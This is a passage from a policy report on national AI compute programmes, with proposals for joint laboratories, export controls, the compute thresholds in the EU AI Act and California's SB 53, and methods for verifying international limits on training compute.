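Abecassis and colleagues point out that most of the text used to train frontier models is already public, and that the expensive part is having experts write and label examples. Several states could share that cost. They could also pool private data, if companies would license it in return for early access to the models.

South Korea has done some of this at home, by licensing Korean books, news and broadcasts for its contest and adding some government records. Such archives should help a model with Korean language and culture, but SK Telecom already had text it did not use, so more archives would probably not have made its training run much larger.

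Smaller languages have a shortage of training text. About 6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus were in languages other than English. An even split among 1,810 languages would give each about 3 billion tokens, but a few large languages dominate, so most had far less. A state whose language has little text must train mainly on other languages and hope that the model's knowledge carries over.

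Models that act as agents also need training environments, a kind of data made up of simulated tasks whose results a program can check. Engineers have to build these environments, so a national library helps little. But Upstage's large gain in fixing real software bugs suggests that a national team can build them.

### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues, from Oxford University's AI governance initiative and other institutions, set out the most detailed case for a joint laboratory. They argue that mid-sized states must choose between depending on American or Chinese models, which foreign governments could withhold, and using weaker ones. A partnership could avoid both by sharing the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

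One proposal is for a joint laboratory with a few core research sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed leaders would make daily decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The laboratory would also bet on new methods that depend less on scale. Even if it never reached the frontier, the members would still have better infrastructure, data and engineers.

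For compute, the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues relies on existing supercomputers such as JUPITER and on the five planned European gigafactories, which they expect by 2027. They project that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and a single leading cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They acknowledge that staying competitive takes many runs and constant research, but give neither a total budget nor a number of staff.

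### Rival plans and objections

Leicht does give a budget, of about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
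| Foreign AI agents | 3 |

He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. If all went well, the laboratory might have a frontier model within two years of launching. He describes his numbers as informed guesses and does not expect governments to pay.

Other proposals differ over who should lead and what to build. Taipei Times (2025) published a call for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would pretrain open models for companies and universities to adapt. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) prefers a partnership of allies led by the United States. That would make chips easier to obtain but leave the other members dependent on the United States, which the Oxford group wants to be able to do without.

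Many critics think states should not build frontier models at all. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that mid-sized states can lead in adapting such models to their governments and economies. In *Against Comparative Advantage*, featuresandtargets takes a middle position, arguing that national models are worth having as a fallback that nobody can switch off, even if they never compete with the best. Leicht considers such half measures useful for some purposes but not a solution to losing access to the frontier.

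A cheaper option is to bargain for access. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* suggests that allies first pool their control of essential supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, and build a laboratory only if that fails. It concedes that the Dutch machines have so far given Europe almost no leverage, because Washington can retaliate in trade and defence. Leicht's laboratory would need the same leverage to keep buying American chips.

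### The budgets against late-2026 spending

The blueprint's projection that a training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 has held up well. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours in 8-bit arithmetic, which would cost $0.7 billion at $2 an hour, or $1.4 billion in 16-bit.

The blueprint's estimate of what a cluster would cost was much too low. It projected $5.7 billion for 2026, but Colossus 2 cost around $36 billion, including buildings, at about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Even if a third of that went on buildings and power equipment, the computing hardware cost more than the blueprint projected for 2028.

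The annual cost of research is a bigger problem for the plan. If OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on research, as it did in 2025, that year's research compute will cost about as much as the roughly €20 billion the European Union has committed to AI infrastructure. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, well above the cost of Leicht's whole project. However, much of that computing power will serve paying customers, and a new laboratory would have few of those at first.

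Five gigafactories with 100,000 Blackwell chips each would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If they opened at the end of 2027 and the partnership had all of them throughout 2028, it could put 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP into a final training run, assuming 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic and the same share of compute for the final run as at OpenAI. At MiniMax's share, the figure would be 7 × 10²⁷. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, they would by then use 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the partnership could reach 12 to 28 per cent of that. If they only doubled each year, it could match or nearly match them. The blueprint's compute plan is therefore plausible if frontier growth slows and Europe gives one laboratory nearly all the machines it has promised to many users.

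Leicht's 3 million chips are equivalent to about 7.5 million H100s. OpenAI could have nearly that many by the end of 2026, but Leicht's laboratory would take four years to install them, and even $500 billion might not be enough.

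## What wider distribution does to export controls and compute thresholds

Governments steer AI development through computing power mainly with export controls, which restrict who can buy advanced chips, and compute thresholds, which place legal duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. Both are easier to apply when a few companies train all the largest models. No published training run from a national programme has clearly crossed even the lower of the two best-known thresholds, but several governments own machines that could do so within three months.

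### Why governments regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling chips and their use. It gives four reasons why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and megawatts of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them from one buyer, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count them. Finally, very few firms make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

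National clusters add no new chipmakers, so the governments at the start of the supply chain can still refuse sales. They have much less control over how the chips are used, because the host country decides who runs what on them once they arrive. A cluster of 10,000 chips is also small enough to be hard to spot in satellite images.

### American export rules in late 2026

For a few months in 2025, American policy was to limit how many chips most countries could have. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, put countries in three tiers. According to *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), 18 close partners could buy almost freely, most of the world faced a cap on its total, and about 25 countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed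 most of the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States no longer caps national totals, which would have limited national clusters directly.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to countries on several American lists, including the arms-embargo list. The rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. In those five countries, American companies and their subsidiaries can receive chips without a licence if the seller reports the shipment.

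A second requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, that is

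989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit equals about 760 H100s. (The answer is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the speed doubles when the bits halve.) In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than SK Telecom used to pretrain A.X K1. The limit therefore catches far smaller training runs than either of the thresholds discussed below.

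This requirement closes much of an old gap. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American officials decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent such arrangements.

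The rule's effect on a national programme depends on which country it is in and who owns the chips. A Brazilian ministry needs a licence for its own cluster, but an American cloud company can build one in Brazil without a licence. This makes it easier for a country like Brazil to host chips owned by American companies than to buy its own.

The United States sets conditions on licensed sales to national programmes case by case and does not always publish them. In 2025 it withheld details of the conditions for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, so outsiders cannot tell whether those conditions limit what the buyers may train. The November rule is provisional, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

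### Whether dependence on American chips preserves control

The November rule mainly restricts where chips go and which foreign companies use them. It does not limit the size of the models a friendly state may train for itself, so it would not stop South Korea from using every GPU its government owns to train one model.

American influence comes mostly from control over future shipments. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, after which they "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers later changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. Any host that wants to keep buying, including any state trying to keep up with the frontier, has a strong reason to comply.

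But a country that is refused new chips can still train models on the ones it has. At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in about five months without any further shipments from Nvidia. The United States therefore has a good deal of control over how far a state that depends on American chips trails the frontier, but much less over whether that state eventually trains a model of a given size.

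The United States has some control over chips already abroad when American companies operate them. Richardson and colleagues suggest using these operators alongside export controls. This works for a leased site such as Stargate UAE but hardly at all for Alps or JUPITER, which public institutions run. The United States therefore has less control over chips in state-run clusters than over the same chips in an American company's foreign data centre.

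Even these states need their suppliers, as the Swiss engineers did on Alps. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and other American companies give buyers more control over their machines and data, but often rearrange their dependence on foreign suppliers. Using AMD chips, as Finland's LUMI supercomputer does, would not help a state avoid American export rules, because AMD is also American. Using Chinese chips would, but China sells far fewer and has enormous demand at home.

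### What the EU and California thresholds cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares how the two laws treat the cases that matter most for national clusters.

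| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| State bodies | Covered, since the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities | Unclear, since the law applies to any "person" but its definitions do not explain the word |
| Research | Exempt if research is the model's only purpose | No exemption in the definitions or main duties |
| Defence | AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt | No general exemption, but risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" do not count |

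The research exemption in the EU AI Act probably does not cover a release like Apertus, because a public university that lets anyone download a model has given it purposes other than research. The defence exemption is much wider because it depends on how a system is used, not on who built it. A company that trains a model solely for a defence ministry could avoid the Act's duties, however much compute it used.

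SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a short report before they release a model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The revenue test suits companies better than governments, because a ministry could spend billions of dollars on a model and still have no revenue in the ordinary sense. A ministry that kept the model for its own staff would also have no release to report on.

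Both laws also largely fail to cover adapting someone else's model, which takes less compute than training a new one. Under SB 53, compute spent on fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, but a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, 10²⁶ operations. One of Britain's million-GPU-hour awards supplies about 1.4 per cent of that. The European Commission's guidelines treat whoever adapts a model as the provider of a new one if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the original's training compute. For a model just over the EU threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than two of the British awards would supply. A state could therefore add dangerous abilities to a downloaded model without meeting either test.

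### State-backed runs that would cross them

None of the ten national pretraining runs compared earlier reached 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest, Apertus 70B, used two-thirds of that. Continued pretraining for Apertus 1.5 raised the model's total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴, still 2.4 × 10²⁴ short. At the speed measured on Alps, post-training would need about 2.2 million GPU-hours to make up the difference. The project used around 7 million GPU-hours on post-training, experiments and other work for its two models, so this model could conceivably have reached 10²⁵ FLOP, though most of that time probably wasn't spent on post-training it.

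A state-owned company may already have trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least that much compute, which ends in mid-2025, includes Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be more than any of the ten national models used, and 29 per cent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the year Aramco announced Metabrain. Epoch AI grades the estimate as low-precision, and it is only 10 per cent above the threshold, so Metabrain could easily be on either side. The list also includes two models from Mistral, which France has promoted as a national champion.

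National machines could support much larger runs than these. The next table gives upper limits, assuming a 90-day run on every chip at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hardware | 16-bit (FLOP) | 8-bit (FLOP) | Could cross 10²⁵ | Could cross 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Alps, Switzerland | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| JUPITER, Germany | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Only in 8-bit |
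| South Korean government GPUs, 2027 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| One planned European gigafactory | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

Many more states could therefore train a model above the EU threshold than above California's. The JUPITER row also shows a weakness in any limit set in operations, since numerical precision alone can decide whether a run crosses it.

### How many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP

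Even without national clusters, the number of models above California's threshold should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that other developers' runs will be smaller than the largest by roughly the same proportions as since 2010, adjusting for how many come close to it.

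The first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The projections for those dates fall to about 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and rise to about 80 and 528 if it booms. They leave out secret models and count a base model only once, however many versions developers make from it, so a regulator could face many more.

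Few of these models would be near the frontier. In the central projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth as much compute as that year's largest training run. By then, a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would apply mostly to models far behind the best.

National clusters could add many training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP to the world total. One European gigafactory has enough computing power for about 60 such runs a year. If it spent a tenth of its time on final training runs, as OpenAI does, it could produce six. Five gigafactories could produce about 30 a year, as many as Epoch AI projects for the whole world by early 2027. The real number should be lower because these machines will serve many users who want far smaller runs.

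Legislators could raise the threshold as the frontier moves. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a California agency to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. If California always set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, it would now be about 10²⁶. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years, and almost every national project would be exempt.

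That would be reasonable if only the most capable models were dangerous, but according to the law's own findings, models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day and need further legislation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a state could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2025 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, which Isambard-AI could supply within 90 days. A compute threshold works well for finding the developers most likely to discover a new danger, but not for tracking everyone who can later reproduce it.

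### Governing through hosted machines

A government can influence AI developers without training models itself, for example by requiring them to pass an audit before they use data centres on its territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examines which states could do this. It lists the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) of six large American and Chinese companies as of October 2023, and records which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each.

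They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, 101 of them with GPUs. The United States and China had 49 of those 101. The researchers put countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 other places with A100s or H100s, chips suited to training. These could set rules for the development of models.
- The "Compute South" is 13 places with only the older V100, which is better suited to running models. These could decide which systems companies may run locally.
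- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, including all the world's poorer countries. These have no such control through cloud data centres.

The categories depend on the type of chip, not the number, which cloud companies keep secret. A region with a few dozen A100s would put its host country in the Compute North, but a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 10,000 of them for 90 days. The census therefore probably overstates how many states could influence the training of a large model through these companies.

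Lehdonvirta and colleagues' classification also leaves out public machines. It puts Switzerland in the Compute South despite its Alps supercomputer, and Finland, despite its LUMI supercomputer, in the Compute Desert with the Emirates. They recognise that rich countries can make up for a lack of cloud computing by buying their own machines. But a state that owns a cluster gains authority mainly over the cluster's users, who are mostly domestic researchers and companies. It gains none over OpenAI or Anthropic unless they want to rent the cluster.

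A later Oxford census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found training hardware in 24 countries. This suggests that hosting is spreading, but the two counts are not directly comparable. The later census added three European companies and found AI hardware in only one South American country, while the first had found GPUs in four. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had data centres run by domestic companies in the sample.

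### More regulators and more developers

If dozens of states hosted AI chips, no single government could decide what developers may build. Smaller countries could demand safety tests, and a developer favoured by one government would still have to deal with the others. This would benefit anyone worried about a few companies and two governments controlling the most powerful models.

For now, wider distribution seems to give few additional states the power to block a frontier training run. A training run within a factor of five of today's frontier needs at least 32,500 H100s running in 8-bit arithmetic. Outside the United States and China, the largest known sites that meet that requirement are DayOne's in Malaysia and the first phase of Stargate UAE, if they have opened as planned. Malaysia and the UAE could block a frontier run on their territory, but most of the states in CNAS's index have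 no comparable site to regulate. The five European gigafactories together would hold only about 2.5 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026.

More hosts can also mean that each has less power over developers. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers can usually send training jobs abroad without losing speed, because training doesn't require quick responses to users. A developer that disliked Malaysia's audits could train in another country. Running models for the public is harder to move because distance slows the answers, so hosts have more power over which models people use than over which models developers train. Hosts could agree on common rules to stop companies from playing them off against one another, but agreement becomes harder as the number of hosts grows.

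The new developers will probably be well below the frontier. National clusters of 5,000 to 25,000 chips can train models using between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but mostly below California's. More developers at that level mean more organisations that could release a model carelessly or have one stolen. But anyone can already download open-weight models better than the ones these states have trained, so the added danger is mainly that a state could use its own cluster to train a model with abilities that the developers of open models leave out. For example, Moonshot reduced the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material from its training data.

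### Governments that regulate their own projects

Several governments are becoming both developers and regulators of AI. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models while helping to fund the computers Europeans will train them on. California has the same two roles on a smaller scale, since SB 53 both regulates AI developers and begins planning for a public cluster called CalCompute. A government that has spent billions on a national model may be reluctant to delay its release over a failed safety test.

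Public ownership also removes an outside check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments oversee AI developers by verifying customers' identities, recording large computing jobs and cutting off customers who break the rules. This works because the cloud company, the developer and the regulator are separate organisations. On a national cluster, one government may own the machine, choose the developer and enforce the law. An independent regulator or a court could still intervene, but a defence ministry could avoid both if the law exempts its work.

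Owning chips can also make a government a better regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, would have struggled to run its study of malicious training data without a machine like Isambard-AI. Operators of public machines also record who received computing time, and some publish those records, so outsiders can follow a civilian project on Isambard-AI or Alps more easily than a private laboratory's experiments. The conflict of interest is most serious for secret projects, which could cross the EU threshold even on a machine the size of Alps.

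Frazier expects that states which treat AI as a matter of sovereignty will concentrate control in their security agencies and put military uses first. Most models from the published national programmes are for languages, science and public services, which gives his prediction little support so far, though military projects would be less likely to be made public. Frazier proposes agreements that give countries better access to advanced chips in return for openness about how they use them. The United States could ask for such terms while most national programmes depend on its chips. In July 2026 it instead dropped the licence requirement for Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces.

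## What wider distribution does to international verification

No international agreement limits the compute a state may use to train a model, so the evidence on whether anyone could verify compliance with such a limit comes from draft treaties, engineering studies and the history of arms control. This evidence suggests that the spread of national clusters matters most if the limit is low. A limit near today's frontier would require inspecting a few giant sites, while one a thousand times lower would cover almost every national AI programme.

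Diplomacy has not yet extended to compute limits. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

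Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rate rules on AI weapons as the hardest to verify of the agreements they studied, and these would remain so even after five years of serious effort. They think states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of such effort. Partners can already verify agreements to pool chips because they see how the shared machines are used.

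### What a verifier needs to know

A verifier, which could be another state or an international body, needs to know where the large clusters are, who runs them and what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into four checks. For Switzerland's Apertus model, the verifier would first confirm that the declared training run produced Apertus, then check that the run and the model obeyed the rules, account for everything else the Alps supercomputer did that year, and make sure that Switzerland had no undeclared cluster of similar size.

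A verifier needs to search for undeclared clusters only once if it also tracks every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this point in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they compare eight treaty proposals. This is a reason to start tracking early, since the verifier will have to find any chips sold before an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 3.4 million chips outside China that belong to smaller or unknown owners, enough for ten runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. That total includes chips in national clusters, though most such clusters are far better documented than the private holdings.

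### Methods and their readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips and enforcing rules on them, from deployable now to speculative. The table combines these ratings with Baker and colleagues' assessment of methods that rely on staff or network records.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a state says its clusters are, and which chips they contain | Possible now |
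| Satellite images and power records | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | Deployable now |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether they are switched on | Deployable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know about undeclared work | Possible now, but reliability unclear |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
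| Timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Network and power records of jobs | Whether a cluster's activity matches its declared jobs | Needs research |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | That the declared run produced the model | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research |

The methods that locate clusters are therefore much closer to use than those that show what a cluster has computed.

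Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They work without the host's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, for example, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. For smaller sites, a verifier would depend on registries and inspections.

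Timed signals can limit where a chip could be because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. At that price, a group of states could try it on their own public machines before any treaty exists.

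Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors can also confirm that a cluster is switched off, but the owner then cannot use it.

### Checking what a cluster has computed

An inspector in a hall of 10,000 running chips cannot see whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. Power use and network traffic provide clues. Ansari reports that software using such measurements identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model when the operator cooperated. That accuracy is good enough for deciding where to look more closely, but too low to support an accusation. If the software had classified one job from each of the roughly 1,000 projects on Britain's Isambard-AI in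 its first year, it would have misjudged about 50.

Rerunning small parts of the work would give better evidence. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data came next. The verifier picks two consecutive copies, trains the earlier one on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one. Repeating this for a random sample of pairs gives good grounds for believing the whole record, and takes a small fraction of the original computation. The verifier then compares the total computation in the declared jobs with what the cluster could have done, judging by its power use.

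Few states would hand their models and data to a rival for this test. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. While training runs, equipment at the cluster calculates a short code from the data and gives the code to the verifier. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it would change if the data were altered. The developer later takes the data to the neutral centre, where a matching code proves that the data is the original. The tests run there, and only the results leave the centre.

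*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting such evidence where a whole cluster connects to the outside world. This would need much less equipment than monitoring every chip. Alps, for example, has 10,752 GPUs, but its computing centre's entire external connection carries only 400 gigabits per second. The method cannot help find undeclared clusters.

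Estimates of when these methods will be ready differ mainly because they assume different hardware. Ansari expects metering built into new chips to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for those chips to become common. Harack and colleagues prefer to add monitoring equipment to the networks around existing chips, and think it might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. That looks too optimistic for a full system, since they also say that its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. But their broader estimate of a few years is plausible, because chipmakers would not have to redesign anything. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, likewise conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need joint testing.

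### Which national machines each limit would cover

One H100 running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Dividing a compute limit by that number gives the number of H100s needed to reach the limit in one 90-day run. The table compares four limits with the national machines and the ten national pretraining runs described earlier.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s in 16-bit | H100s in 8-bit | National machines large enough | National runs above the limit |
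|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 163 | Nearly all, including Poland's Helios | 7 of 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 1,625 | Isambard-AI, Alps, JUPITER, Italy's Leonardo, Abu Dhabi's government cloud, South Korea's largest cluster | None |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 16,250 | JUPITER, in 8-bit only; planned European gigafactories | None |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 163,000 | Planned European gigafactories, in 8-bit only | None |

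Apertus used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the lowest limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that limit, its developers would have had to stop after about a seventh of their training text. South Korea's Motif 3 used 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP before post-training, which probably pushed its total above the limit.

The middle two limits, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, match the EU's and California's domestic thresholds, but the higher one would be much easier to verify. Satellites could find any cluster able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, whereas a cluster able to reach 10²⁵ in that time could be a third of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Smaller clusters could still reach 10²⁶ by running for longer than 90 days, so a verifier enforcing that limit would also want to know about clusters of 10,000 chips.

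As training methods improve, a treaty that aims to hold capability constant must lower its compute limit and cover smaller clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit must fall just as fast. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the relevant cluster would shrink from 32,500 H100s to 10,000 in about 13 months, and satellites would then begin to miss some clusters of that size.

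### The limits in actual proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It has four numerical limits:

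- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The draft counts every operation in full even at low precision, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

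These rules would cover much ordinary national research. Isambard-AI gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and a user who used the whole award on one run would need approval from both inspectors. Continued pretraining of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit for existing models. A state could still adapt a 400-billion-parameter model with ten billion tokens, which would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, but only under supervision.

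Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and defend them as cautious because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. They chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the main limit. The draft also allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and lets states keep running existing models on monitored chips. Under the draft, most research on Isambard-AI could probably continue, but South Korea's model contest could not continue in its present form.

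Other proposals fit national programmes more easily. Baker and colleagues design their checks for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP and above. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a limit equal to about the compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. No published national model would come near that limit.

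### More states whose agreement is needed

Each additional state that could break a treaty's limit alone is another whose refusal matters. Suppose every such state had a 90 per cent chance of signing, independently of the rest. Two states would both sign 81 per cent of the time, but twelve would all sign only 28 per cent of the time. In reality governments influence one another, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all others through pressure and benefits such as access to chips. They also warn that a deal between the two alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

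Their draft keeps decisions manageable by giving only those two states a veto at first. That restriction may be hard to maintain if a dozen other states have large clusters and must open them to foreign inspectors. Every new veto would also make it harder to lower the limits, which would have to fall regularly as training methods improve.

States outside the agreement could also build frontier-scale capacity. Finke considers a treaty between NATO's members and China, which would leave out Switzerland, the UAE, South Korea, Japan, India and Malaysia. Finke thinks all states able to host frontier development would probably join, but plans in case some do not. If an outsider bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building, members might want to withdraw in time to stay ahead. Finke therefore recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months, about the shortest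 time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

The lower the limit, the more states could cause such a crisis. An H100 costs roughly $32,000 including buildings, so enough chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $10 billion, which few governments would spend. Enough chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $100 million, which is less than the AI funding many governments have already announced.

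National programmes may also make states less willing to accept some verification methods. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist hardware that lets a foreign authority switch off their machines. A government that bought a cluster to escape dependence on Washington has more reason than most to object. Inspections by an international body should be easier to accept, since they don't give anyone the power to switch off the machines.

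### More sites, but easier ones to inspect

The number of large sites need not overwhelm inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Epoch AI's satellite-based database covers fewer than 100 AI sites, and CNAS's index lists about 110 government-backed infrastructure projects, many of them small or unfinished. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would be a much larger task. If only a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters of 100, there would be about 20,000 such clusters.

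Public research machines should be among the simplest sites to check, since their operators already record who used them. A verifier could compare Apertus's published chip-hours with its model size and token count without visiting Switzerland. If the British government took all of Isambard-AI for a secret 90-day run, thousands of users would notice they had lost access. None of this applies to a military cluster, where the draft treaty allows less intrusive inspection.

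Running large clusters also gives states the skills needed for verification. The engineers who traced faults through every layer of Alps would know what a normal training record looks like and could question an implausible one. If the only competent inspectors were American and Chinese, every other treaty member would have to trust those two countries. With experts in Switzerland, Britain, South Korea and elsewhere, members could form their own views, and an international body would have more people to recruit.

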